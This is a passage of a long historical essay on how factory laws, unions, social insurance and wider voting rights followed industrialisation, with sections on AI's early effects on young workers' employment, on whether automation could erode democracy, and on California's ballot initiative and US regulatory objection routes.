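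Four inspectors could not police 4,000 mills, and owners widely evaded the Act, according to UK Parliament's history of it. The inspectors also had trouble establishing a child's age, because England did not register births until 1837. The Act relied on a doctor to certify that a child had the "ordinary Strength and Appearance" of a nine-year-old. Spartacus Educational's *Factory Inspectors* reports that the inspectors soon complained that ages were hard to check.

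The official number of children in textile factories still fell from 56,000 to 33,000 within a few years, according to figures from the economist Clark Nardinelli in Ruhr University Bochum's *Factory Acts*. False certificates must account for some of this fall. Nardinelli also argued that the long decline of child labour owed more to better machines and rising family incomes than to the law.

Another economist, Howard Marvel, suspected that the owners of big steam-powered mills gained from the Act. Their rivals with water wheels lost time in dry weather and needed long hours to catch up. The Act let water mills recover only three hours of lost time a week. Marvel's argument helps explain why some owners wanted inspectors, but not why workers had been marching for shorter hours.

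Though few, the inspectors were useful because they had to report what they found, and Parliament learned from their reports where the law was failing. In 1844 Parliament required guards on dangerous machinery and limited women to 12 hours a day, and in 1847 it set a ten-hour day for women and everyone under 18. The National Archives' *1833 Factory Act* notes that no rules protected adult men. But many mills could not run without women and children, so men's hours also fell once Parliament banned relays in the 1850s.

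### The legalisation of unions

Adult men had to rely on collective bargaining, which was illegal in Britain for the first quarter of the nineteenth century. Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to combine for higher pay. Employers were subject to similar rules, but the government did not enforce them. Acemoglu and Johnson cite reports that mill owners agreed not to hire workers who had left other nearby mills.

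Parliament repealed the ban in 1824. Francis Place, the master tailor who organised the campaign, believed that workers formed unions mainly because the law oppressed them, and that unions would fade once they were legal. Instead, a wave of strikes followed. Unions remained lawful, but in 1825 employers got Parliament to restore penalties for intimidation and obstruction, terms that judges could interpret broadly.

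Unions still had little protection in court. In 1867 judges ruled that a boilermakers' union could not recover money from an official who had kept it, because the union's rules restrained trade. Many urban workmen gained the vote that same year. Parliament protected union funds in 1871 and legalised peaceful picketing in 1875. Even then, unions mostly organised skilled men. In 1892, when continuous official figures begin, about 1.6 million people, roughly a tenth of the workforce, belonged to a union.

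### German social insurance

In Germany, protection came from a government that was trying to suppress the workers' movement. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck banned socialist organisations in 1878 and then offered workers insurance, hoping to make them loyal to the state. The German parliament passed insurance laws covering sickness in 1883, accidents in 1884, and disability and old age in 1889. Liberals objected to state compulsion, while the Social Democrats considered the laws a bribe and voted against them. Some industrialists supported insurance because they expected it to reduce lawsuits from injured workers, who could sue an employer at fault under an 1871 law.

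Workers paid two-thirds of the sickness insurance contributions and employers one-third. Employers paid the whole cost of accident insurance through associations for each industry, so every member had a reason to want the others to run safer factories. The associations could write safety rules and send inspectors, much as the Hartford boiler insurers did. The pension began at 70, and few workers lived that long.

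Bismarck's insurance outlasted him but did not win him the loyalty he wanted, and by 1890 the Social Democrats were winning more votes than any other party. The economists Stefan Bauernschuster, Anastasia Driva and Erik Hornung compared insured and uninsured occupations in Prussia and found that the sickness law reduced deaths, especially from infectious diseases. But Bismarck resisted stricter factory inspection throughout his time in office, so Germany compensated workers for harm before it passed many of the laws meant to prevent it.

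### Bargaining power or demand for labour?

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers shared in the gains from industrial machinery only after they had acquired power of their own. Employers decide whether to hire based on what one more worker would add (marginal productivity), rather than on average output per worker. A machine can raise the average and still lower the marginal. For example, an automatic mill that needs only one attendant has enormous output per worker, but its owner has no reason to hire a second. Wages therefore tend to rise when technology creates new tasks for people, as the railways and engineering did from the middle of the nineteenth century. Even then, Acemoglu and Johnson say, workers need bargaining power to claim a share, and British workers got it as unions grew and more men could vote.

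City Journal's review disputes the credit this gives to unions, arguing that workers compete with other workers, not with employers, so pay depends on who else is willing to do the job. The mill owners' hiring pact is a good reply, since it stopped them from competing for labour as they would in a free market. Noahpinion's *Book review* raises the more serious objection that China and Bangladesh built their clothing industries on descendants of the British machines, and wages in China rose very fast even though the country does not allow independent unions. This suggests that demand for labour can raise wages without much help from bargaining. However, China and Bangladesh could sell to countries that were already rich, which Britain in 1800 could not.

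Allen explains the British record without any role for unions. In his model, new technology raises the demand for capital, so profits rise. Owners invest part of their profits, and once the stock of capital has caught up with the technology, wages grow along with output. Simulations of this model reproduce both the pause in wage growth and the recovery, so the record doesn't prove that unions were necessary. Unions may still have had an effect, because a model can fit the record while leaving out something that mattered.

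The timing of wage growth also favours demand over unions as the explanation. Acemoglu and Johnson's later paper reports wide agreement that real wages were growing steadily from the mid or late 1830s, more than thirty years before unions were secure in law. Their earlier book, *Power and Progress*, had claimed that the new machines "did not raise worker incomes for almost a hundred years" (quoted in the IMF's 2023 review). In Allen's figures, real wages grew by 0.86 percent a year from 1830 to 1860. From 1860 to 1900 they grew by 1.61 percent a year, faster than output per worker. This faster growth coincided with the new union laws, but also with cheap American grain, and unions that covered a tenth of the workforce could hardly have raised the national average much by themselves.

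Rising productivity and demand for labour probably explain most of the growth in pay, but they did much less to improve safety or shorten hours. Bangladeshi garment workers' incomes had been rising for years when the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Managers had ordered workers back inside after cracks appeared in the walls. Afterwards, unions and foreign clothing brands signed a binding agreement on factory inspections.

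### AI and young workers

American payroll records are the closest thing to an early wage record for AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP, and ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds employed in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three-fifths grew by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent.

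Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where they use it mainly to assist their own work, employment is flat or rising.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that these are descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates instead. A policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, says that other studies have found weaker hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain from 2022 onwards. That date also fits the interest-rate explanation,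 since central banks were raising rates that year and ChatGPT was released only at the end of it. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone.

Studies based on national surveys had found no spike in unemployment among graduates or other workers exposed to AI by 2025. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of jobs held by recent graduates had diverged only slightly from that of older ones. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group found that unemployment had risen less among the most exposed workers than among the least exposed. These findings are compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to write software but works in a café or has gone back to university does not count as unemployed.

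### If displacement takes years

The handloom weavers are the most worrying precedent, because their pay more than halved in 14 years and almost none of the new institutions were for them. Factory laws and unions mainly helped people who still had jobs in industry. German social insurance covered sickness, accidents and old age, but not unemployment. Britain began insuring workers in a few trades against unemployment in 1911, and Germany introduced unemployment insurance in 1927. If AI displaces workers within a few years, institutions that do not exist yet will probably come too late to help them.

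Rich countries now have institutions that the weavers lacked, and governments can expand them quickly. In March 2020, within weeks of the first pandemic closures, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extended them to the self-employed and to some people whose new jobs had fallen through. State offices struggled to cope and paid large sums to fraudsters, but most of the money reached people within months. Existing unions can also act quickly. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI after a strike of less than five months.

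Unemployment insurance and unions do least for the group identified in the payroll data. American unemployment insurance normally requires a recent work record, and a union cannot easily represent someone nobody has hired. According to The Irish Times (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson accept that "new methods for organizing workers" may be needed.

Senator Warner's National Workforce Transition Fund would pay for retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep their staff, using revenue linked to the depreciation of AI data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. The evidence on retraining is mixed. A 2012 federal evaluation of the main American programme for workers displaced by imports found that, four years after losing their jobs, participants earned less than similar workers who had not taken part. A later study by the economist Benjamin Hyman found large gains that faded over about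 ten years. The retention grants would help people who already have jobs, so a subsidy for hiring and training beginners would fit the current evidence better. Warner and the Republican senator Mike Rounds have also proposed a commission to study what Congress should do, which makes sense only if displacement is slow.

Representative Jayapal's charter would do more to change who holds power. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would give a union representative and a public-interest advocate seats on the board of every AI company, and would require the companies to recognise unions and bargain with them. AI companies could not make employees train systems designed to replace them. A tax on certain uses of data would help fund payments to Americans.

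German experience suggests that the board seats would have modest effects. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining found that companies where workers held a third of the board seats paid about the same wages as similar companies without worker seats, though they invested more. Also, most of the young people who can't find work as programmers or customer service agents would have worked for banks, retailers and other firms that buy AI, so a union seat at the company that sells it gives them little influence over hiring. The payments could reach them, but Jayapal has so far published only a framework, not a bill.

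Officials also struggle to know in advance which workers to protect. The economist Paul Seabright, reviewing *Power and Progress* in the TLS (2024), points out that almost every technology complements some workers' skills and replaces others', and that these effects are hard to predict. This is an argument for insuring anyone whose income falls, whatever the cause, rather than reserving funds for occupations that officials expect AI to affect.

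Governments could find out sooner how AI is affecting workers. The best current evidence on AI and young workers comes from one private payroll company, whose clients are larger than the typical American firm and employ more people in occupations exposed to AI. The factory inspectors of 1833 could order any mill owner to send them information about the people employed and the work they did. A modern version of that power would let a labour department collect monthly hiring figures by age and occupation from all large employers.

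## Did industrial technology help to widen the right to vote?

Many British workers won the vote during the same century in which they won factory laws and legal unions. Before the Reform Act of 1832, about 12 percent of men in the United Kingdom could vote. The share rose to 17 percent after that Act, 33 percent after the Act of 1867 and about 55 percent after the Act of 1884. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men and to many women over 30, and in 1928 it gave women the vote on the same terms as men.

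Each of these reforms needed the support of people who already had power, even though the new voters might use their votes to tax them. Britain was industrialising over the same century, and this may have helped to persuade those in power by provoking riots, crowding people into towns that needed sewers, or making it possible to move and feed enormous armies.

### A promise the rich cannot keep

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) gives the best-known explanation. In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can revolt only in occasional crises, such as a depression or a lost war. The elite can offer the poor money during a crisis, but it has no reason to keep paying once the crisis ends, and the poor know this. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because they can then set taxes between crises too. The model assumes that the elite cannot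 take the vote back.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country has 90 poor people who earn 10 a year each and 10 rich people who earn 210 each, for a total of 3,000. The highest workable tax is 25 percent, because above that rate people move their wealth into activities the government cannot tax. The government shares the revenue equally, so everyone gets 7.5. A poor person pays 2.5 in tax and ends up with 15. A revolt during a crisis always succeeds, but it destroys 61 percent of the economy. From then on, the poor share the remaining 1,170 a year, or 13 each, and the rich get nothing. People value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, so a permanent income of 10 a year is worth 100 today.

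| Outcome, starting in a crisis year | Yearly income of a poor person | Value today to a poor person | Value today to a rich person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concession and no revolt | 10 | 100 | 2,100 |
| Revolt | 13 | 130 | 0 |
| Transfers during crises, with a crisis in 10% of years | 15 in a crisis, otherwise 10 | 109.5 | 2,014.5 |
| Transfers during crises, with a crisis in 80% of years | 15 in a crisis, otherwise 10 | 141 | 1,731 |
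| The vote | 15 | 150 | 1,650 |

If crises are rare, temporary transfers are worth less to the poor than a revolt, so the rich have to offer the vote or lose everything. If crises come in most years, the poor can count on the transfers continuing and will accept them. If *q* is the chance of a crisis in any year, the transfers are worth 105 + 45*q*, which exceeds the 130 that a revolt is worth when *q* is above about 56 percent.

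In the full game, the poor have more reason to accept a transfer in one crisis if they expect to get the vote at the next. With crises in 10 percent of years, that expectation raises the transfer's value to about 129, just short of the 130 needed to put off reform. With crises in 20 percent of years, the transfer is worth 137, so the rich could put off reform. Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected the paper's main proposition, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on their correction.

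The model surprisingly implies that well-organised workers, who can threaten the elite all the time, are less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced social insurance without becoming a democracy. But German men over 25 could already vote for the national parliament in the 1870s. They discount this because landlords controlled rural voters and the parliament could not appoint ministers. Germany therefore fits the model only if the national vote gave voters very little power.

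Women's suffrage is a larger gap in the explanation that elites extended the vote to avoid revolution, since it eventually doubled the electorate. British suffragettes bombed railway stations, but Acemoglu and Robinson do not think they posed a serious threat of revolution. They attribute votes for women mainly to changing social values, though they think such changes poorly explain votes for working men.

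### The Swing riots and the Reform Act of 1832

The 1832 Act is the most closely studied test of the theory. Before it, some boroughs with a handful of voters sent two members to the House of Commons while Manchester sent none. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, saying that he wanted reform to prevent revolution. *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (Osborne, 2024) shows that their quotation joins remarks from two occasions. Osborne also argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a complete change of the electoral system rather than an uprising. This second claim is harder to settle, because in the same speech Grey said that public confidence in Parliament was essential to the "welfare and safety of the country".

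In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) looked at how people voted. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, farm labourers across much of southern and eastern England burned haystacks, extorted money and smashed threshing machines. Historians call these the Swing riots, after the fictional "Captain Swing" whose name was signed on many threatening letters. Low wages and a poor harvest caused much of the anger, and the machines made it worse.

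The riots happened between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. The second election was in effect a referendum on a reform bill that the Whigs supported and most Tories opposed. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They tested whether the Whigs and their Radical allies did better in constituencies near more riots, allowing for each constituency's earlier voting, its economy and its local voting rules. On average, the reformers' share of seats rose from 43 percent in 1830 to 57 percent in 1831, and the riots account for about half of this increase.

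Labourers might have rioted more in places that already favoured reform. To account for this, Aidt and Franck predicted the number of riots in a place partly from its travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent, because the riots began near there and spread along the roads. This method, and another that compared similar constituencies, gave effects two to five times as large. The upper end of that range is hard to believe, since it implies that the riots alone raised the reformers' share by more than twice the actual increase. The direction of the effect is more secure, because the riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which was held before most of them happened.

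But the rioters did not get the vote, and few of them had asked for it. The Act increased the electorate only from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent. In Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, a reform that leaves the poor a minority of voters doesn't guarantee them a share of the wealth, so it cannot prevent a revolt. They suggest that adding a middle class to the model could explain gradual reform. Aidt and Franck suggest more simply that voters may have hoped a limited reform would keep radical leaders and the poor from joining forces. The reform would still be a response to a threat, but it would work by dividing the opposition instead of by giving the poor that guarantee.

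Members of Parliament seem to have reacted differently from voters. In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) studied the Commons vote of March 1831, which the reform bill survived by 302 to 301. They found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform were important, and that some members backed the bill because their own county would gain seats. Violence in towns had some influence, but rural violence did not. Because the bill passed by a single vote, any of these influences could have decided the result.

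Evidence from other countries is also divided. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats systematically led to reform in nineteenth-century Europe and Africa. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) examines every transition to democracy between 1800 and 2015 and finds that some rulers chose reform deliberately, as the king of Denmark did in 1848, but that most cases look less clear-cut.

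### What the elite could gain

An elite may also widen the vote because it expects to benefit. Lizzeri and Persico (2004) note in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that politicians with few voters to please can win elections by handing out jobs and favours. Suppose there are 100 voters, of whom 60 always support the same party and 40 might switch. A politician with a budget of 100 can give each of the 40 a favour worth 2.5, or build a sewer worth 1.5 to everyone. The favours win more votes. If the electorate grows to 1,000, with 400 who might switch, the same budget gives each of them a favour worth only 0.25, so the sewer wins more votes. The 60 loyal voters, who got nothing when politicians handed out favours, now benefit from the sewer, so a majority of the original electorate should support reform even without a threat from people who lack the vote.

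Industrial towns badly needed sewers. In the 1830s life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 years, more than ten years below the national average, and cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32. Diseases that began in poor districts also killed people in rich ones. Local governments' share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase went on drains, clean water and paved roads. Apart from wartime peaks, total public spending did not grow as a share of the economy over the same period.

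Spending on poor relief is evidence against the idea that British reform mainly moved money from rich to poor. It fell from 2 percent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. Acemoglu and Robinson point to later gains, including free schooling in 1891, taxes that rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, and a fall in income inequality that began after about 1870. But these changes came decades after the 1832 Act, which makes it less likely that redistribution was the Act's purpose.

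Lizzeri and Persico's account has its own timing problem. Cholera reached England in the autumn of 1831, months after the government introduced its first reform bill, so the epidemic cannot have prompted the bill, though overcrowding could have. Widening the vote also did not always increase spending on public works. After an 1894 reform extended the vote in town elections, the affected towns spent less on public goods than towns that had made the change earlier.

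Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of unrest played some part and describe their model as complementary to that explanation. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, by Cox, Fresh and Saiegh, offers a related account of 1832, in which an elite shares power when it cannot pay for a valuable public project alone. The explanations based on unrest and public goods partly overlap, since policing is also a public good and riots increase the demand for it.

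### Railways and conscripts

Railways may have strengthened ordinary men's claim to a vote by allowing states to raise armies that needed millions of them. Before railways, an army far from home could rarely grow beyond what wagons and the surrounding farms could feed. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) uses data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. It finds that railways significantly increased the size of armies, and finds little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point, although many historians trace the mass army to it. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could strike precisely from a distance made mass armies less desirable.

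Conscription makes it harder for a government to justify denying men the vote. Swedish reformers campaigned for "one man, one vote, one gun". Britain's 1918 Act let men who had served in the war vote at 19, two years earlier than other men, and barred most conscientious objectors from voting for five years. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage argue similarly that governments taxed the wealthy heavily during the world wars because conscripts were already making a sacrifice.

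The data on army size establish only that railways led to larger armies. The claim that larger armies led to wider voting rights depends on individual cases, and some of them contradict it. Russia's tsars conscripted millions of men without giving them much say in government. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet southern states kept most of them from voting until the 1960s. Sweden's decisive reform came in 1918, although the country had stayed out of the First World War. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute that reform to an economic crisis, workers' protests and the revolutions in Russia and Germany, which explain it better than gratitude to soldiers does.

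### Printed petitions

Printing, a much older technology, helped people without power to persuade others as well as frighten them. In *Origins of Democratic Culture* (2000), the sociologist David Zaret describes how it changed the petition in seventeenth-century England. By custom, ordinary subjects were not supposed to discuss politics in public. They could petition the Crown or Parliament about a grievance, but only humbly and without stirring up others.

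Censorship broke down in the early 1640s, as the king and Parliament moved towards civil war. Printers found that political texts sold well, and organisers realised they could print a petition, send copies around the country for signature and sell it to people who would never enter Parliament. Opponents printed their own petitions, so readers could compare the arguments, and both sides began to claim that the public agreed with them. Zaret argues that this practice came before the theories that justified it. The Levellers, a radical movement of the late 1640s, used mass petitions to promote a programme that included a much wider right to vote.

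There were also threats, since crowds sometimes delivered the petitions and a civil war was being fought. The gains did not last. In 1661 Parliament banned political petitions with more than 20 signatures unless magistrates or a grand jury approved them, and a year later it restored press censorship. The electorate grew little for the next 170 years. But mass petitioning came back, and in the constituencies that Aidt and Franck studied, petitions for parliamentary reform outnumbered those against it by more than six to one. Since peaceful agitation helped the reform bill pass the Commons while rural riots did not, it is reasonable to give printed petitions some credit for the reform of 1832.

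### If rulers no longer need workers or soldiers

If rulers shared power because they needed ordinary people or feared them, a technology that removed both reasons could put democracy at risk. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, raised this possibility in the 2021 essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed a broader version in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The argument has five steps:

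1. Large democracies were very rare until about two centuries ago, and they spread as countries industrialised.
2. They spread and survived partly because governments depended on ordinary people to work, pay taxes and fight, and because those people could revolt.
3. AI and robots will eventually do most of this work and fighting more cheaply than people can.
4. Strikes, tax boycotts and mutinies will then cost rulers little, and revolts will fail.
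5. Without this leverage, citizens will lose the vote, or their votes will stop affecting what governments do.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can lose political power without a coup or a hostile AI. Companies replace workers with AI to save money, and governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages. The AI companies then have more influence over the law, and they can use that influence to replace people faster. Each decision may look sensible to whoever makes it.

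The history only partly supports the second step. Unrest helped reformers win in 1831, but so did peaceful campaigning and the self-interest of existing voters. Even a government that did not fear unrest might want votes from people who benefit from public services such as good sewers.

Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's taxes. Several Gulf monarchies live largely on oil revenue and give citizens little say, as the argument predicts. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remains one. A 2011 study by the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Even an oil state needs soldiers, police and clerks, though, so it is only a mild version of what Garfinkel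 has in mind.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model also suggests that losing jobs and losing the ability to revolt would have opposite effects on the safety of the rich. In the example with 90 poor people, suppose AI cuts each poor person's earnings from 10 to 2 while the country's total income stays at 3,000. A revolt would still give each of them 13, so they would have far more reason to attempt one. Winning the vote would not satisfy them, because a 25 percent tax would raise their incomes to only 9. Mass unemployment therefore makes the rich less safe, unless machines also protect the rich so well that a revolt would leave a poor person with less than 2. The model leaves out strikes, which unemployed people cannot use, but it implies that automated police and armies are a greater danger to democracy than automated offices.

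Neither kind of automation is close to complete. Total employment was still growing at the American firms that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. Russia and Ukraine have used drones on an enormous scale since 2022, but both have recruited hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

### Would democracy survive anyway?

Institutions often outlive the conditions that produced them. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took away anyone's vote as a result. Pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. This is good evidence that democracy can survive losing one of the conditions that support it, but weaker evidence that it can survive losing all of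 them at once, because every rich democracy in that study still depended on its people's work.

Citizens would also keep their property, but most people own too little for it to give them much power. The poorest half of the world's population owns 2 percent of its wealth, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024). For now voters have other leverage, because AI companies need land and electricity, and the ballot measures of November 2026 show that voters can obstruct data centres.

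AI might strengthen citizens, as printing did. It could help a tenants' group read a city budget, draft a bill or challenge an official decision without hiring a lawyer. But governments can use the same technology to watch people, which used to take a large staff. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people full time in a country of 16 million. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether citizens can use capable AI systems that their government does not control.

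People who carry out a government's orders can refuse them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If machines took over this work, that check would be lost unless their builders designed them to refuse illegal orders or the law kept people in positions where they could refuse. Legislatures would find it easier to impose either requirement while they can still count on human soldiers and police.

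## What new ways of voting and objecting did citizens gain?

American reformers around 1900 believed that railways and other large companies had bought their legislatures, and they campaigned for three devices to give voters more direct control. The initiative lets citizens propose a law by petition and vote on it themselves. The referendum lets them vote on a law the legislature has just passed, and the recall lets them remove an official before the next election. Later in the twentieth century, as Congress handed more decisions to regulators, it gave outsiders new ways to object to regulators' actions.

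### California and the Southern Pacific

The first railway across the continent reached California in 1869. The company that owned the western end, later called the Southern Pacific, soon controlled almost all transport into and within the state. According to Gendzel's *The People versus the Octopus*, the company raised and lowered its freight rates with the market price of the goods it carried, so most of the profit went to the railway instead of the farmer. Towns had to pay for a connection. In 1872 one of the owners told the Los Angeles council that if it refused to pay, "I will make the grass grow in the streets of your city."

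A new state constitution in 1879 was intended to regulate and tax the railway, and Gendzel thinks this drove the company into politics. Its agents bribed legislators, judges and newspaper editors, and ran party conventions from behind the scenes. A 1908 newspaper in the YoreAnaheim archive quotes members of a public commission regretting the company's reputed power "to thwart the will of the people".

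John Randolph Haynes, a rich Los Angeles doctor, founded a league to promote the initiative in 1900 and got it into the city's charter in 1903. Getting it adopted statewide was harder. Franklin Hichborn's *Story of the Session of the California Legislature of 1909* describes the defeat of an initiative amendment that year. In 1910 Hiram Johnson, who had prosecuted San Francisco's political boss, ran for governor on a promise to "kick the railroad out of politics". He won, and his allies took control of the legislature. In October 1911 voters approved the initiative, referendum and recall by about three to one, and gave women the vote in the same election.

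Fox and Hounds Daily's *After 100 Years, It's Time To Stop Bashing The Railroad* (2011) calls the story that Johnson's reformers were fighting railway corruption "mostly bunk". That seems too strong, given how much of the 1910 campaign was about the railway. But the order of events counts against the simplest version of the story. Californians had already beaten the Southern Pacific in an ordinary election before they gained the initiative, and the new legislature passed an ordinary law to regulate it. Johnson's side wanted the initiative as insurance, because they expected the company to recover and thought they might not get a second chance.

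### From petition to law

The Hoover Institution's *Why does California have ballot initiatives, and how do they work?* describes how a petition gets on the ballot today:

1. Anyone may file a proposed law with the attorney general and pay $2,000, which the state refunds if the measure qualifies.
2. The attorney general writes the official title and summary.
3. The sponsors have 180 days to collect signatures. They need 546,651 valid ones for an ordinary law (5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor) or 874,641 for a constitutional amendment (8 percent).
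4. County officials check the signatures, usually by random sample.
5. The secretary of state puts the measure on the ballot.

A simple majority then makes it law. The governor cannot veto it, and the legislature generally cannot change it without the voters' approval.

A referendum also takes 546,651 signatures, but the petition suspends the new law until the vote, so even a group that expects to lose can delay the law. Tax levies and urgent laws are exempt.

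To qualify an ordinary law for the ballot, a campaign has to collect more than 3,000 valid signatures a day for six months. Few volunteer groups can do that. Gendzel puts the cost at over $2 million, and most sponsors pay people to collect signatures.

### Did railways spread the initiative?

South Dakota was the first state to adopt the initiative, in 1898, and about twenty states had it by 1918. The idea came from Switzerland, and an American book describing the Swiss system made it popular with reformers in the 1890s. Railways might still explain which states adopted the initiative, even though they did not inspire it.

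Smith and Fridkin (2008), in *Delegating Direct Democracy*, asked why legislatures would offer voters a power that weakened legislatures. They followed 46 states from 1897 to 1918 and estimated how various conditions affected the chance that a legislature would put the initiative to a popular vote in a given year. Legislatures were more likely to act when the parties were closely matched. They estimated that a legislature where the majority party held 51 percent of the seats was about a third more likely to act than one where it held 61 percent. Younger states were also more likely to act, probably because their party organisations were weaker. Being in the West made no significant difference once Smith and Fridkin controlled for these factors.

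Smith and Fridkin had no direct measure of railway power. Their closest proxy was membership of the Grange, a farmers' organisation that had long fought the railways. States with more Grange members were more likely to act, but the Grange wanted many other things too, so this is weak evidence about railways in particular. The result on party competition is also uncertain. Only 20 legislatures acted, which is few for a model with eleven explanatory variables, and Smith and Fridkin concede that the result may not hold when they average the data over several years.

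In Montana, two copper mine owners fighting over mineral rights shut down production. Thousands of miners lost their jobs and were angry at the companies, and every party endorsed the initiative before the 1904 election. Bridges and Kousser (2011), in *Where Politicians Gave Power to the People*, find a pattern that fits both states. Progressive politicians backed the initiative where a railway, a mining company or a party machine had blocked them in the legislature and they were confident that voters would agree with them.

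### Who wins when money campaigns

Businesses soon learned to use the new system. California's voters rejected a state-owned power company three times in the 1920s, after private utilities had spent more than half a million dollars opposing it. A legislative committee concluded in 1923 that "Victory is on the side of the biggest purse." In 1936 chain stores hired the consulting firm Whitaker and Baxter to overturn a tax on them. In 1976 the nuclear industry spent millions to defeat a measure against nuclear plants.

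Spending was less effective at passing measures than at defeating them. Oil companies spent heavily in 1956 on a measure to loosen drilling rules, and lost. Landlords and estate agents won in 1964 with a measure that protected racial discrimination in housing, but a majority of white voters wanted it anyway. The courts later struck it down.

Gendzel concludes that wealthy interests have captured the ballot initiative, citing the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber's phrase "populist paradox." But Gerber's 1999 book of that name argues against this idea. She studied 168 ballot campaigns in eight states between 1988 and 1992 and found that business groups were good at defeating measures they disliked but poor at passing new ones. Citizen groups with many members were more successful at passing them.

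Sponsors tend to spend most when their measure is in trouble, which makes their money look less effective than it is. When John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser tried to correct for this in a later study of California measures from 1976 to 2004, they found that spending in favour also worked. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on a California measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors, and it passed easily. Stopping a measure is still generally cheaper than passing one, because opponents don't have to collect signatures and only need to raise doubts.

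### Three ways to object to an agency

Agencies now write most rules about technology, and citizens cannot use a petition to put a federal agency's rule on the ballot. Congress gave them three other ways to object.

The first is notice and comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a rule normally has to publish a draft, let anyone comment in writing, and explain its final decision. Pressure for the Act came largely from lawyers and businesses that distrusted New Deal agencies. Commenters have no vote, but they can ask a court to throw out a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. When the FDA proposed requiring processors to heat smoked fish enough to prevent botulism, processors commented that this would ruin smoked whitefish. The FDA issued the rule without answering them, and in 1977 an appeals court refused to enforce it against one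 processor.

Outsiders can also use the Act to save a rule. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the government had not given good enough reasons for cancelling it. The government reinstated the requirement the next year.

The second route is the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. The agency must release them unless an exemption applies, such as national security or trade secrets, and the requester can challenge a refusal in court. A request can supply evidence for a comment, a lawsuit or a newspaper story, but it doesn't delay anything by itself, and sometimes the evidence comes too late. When the Nixon administration refused to release a critical report on its planned supersonic airliner,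 two conservationists sued. They got the report in August 1971, five months after Congress had stopped paying for the aircraft.

The third is the environmental impact statement. Since 1970, federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of any major project they carry out, fund or license, and compare it with alternatives. They may still choose the most harmful option, provided they have studied it. But an opponent who finds a gap in the study can get a court to stop the project until the agency fills the gap. In 1971 a court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had not taken the new law seriously at the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland. The commission issued no new plant licences for about a year and a half while it changed its procedures.

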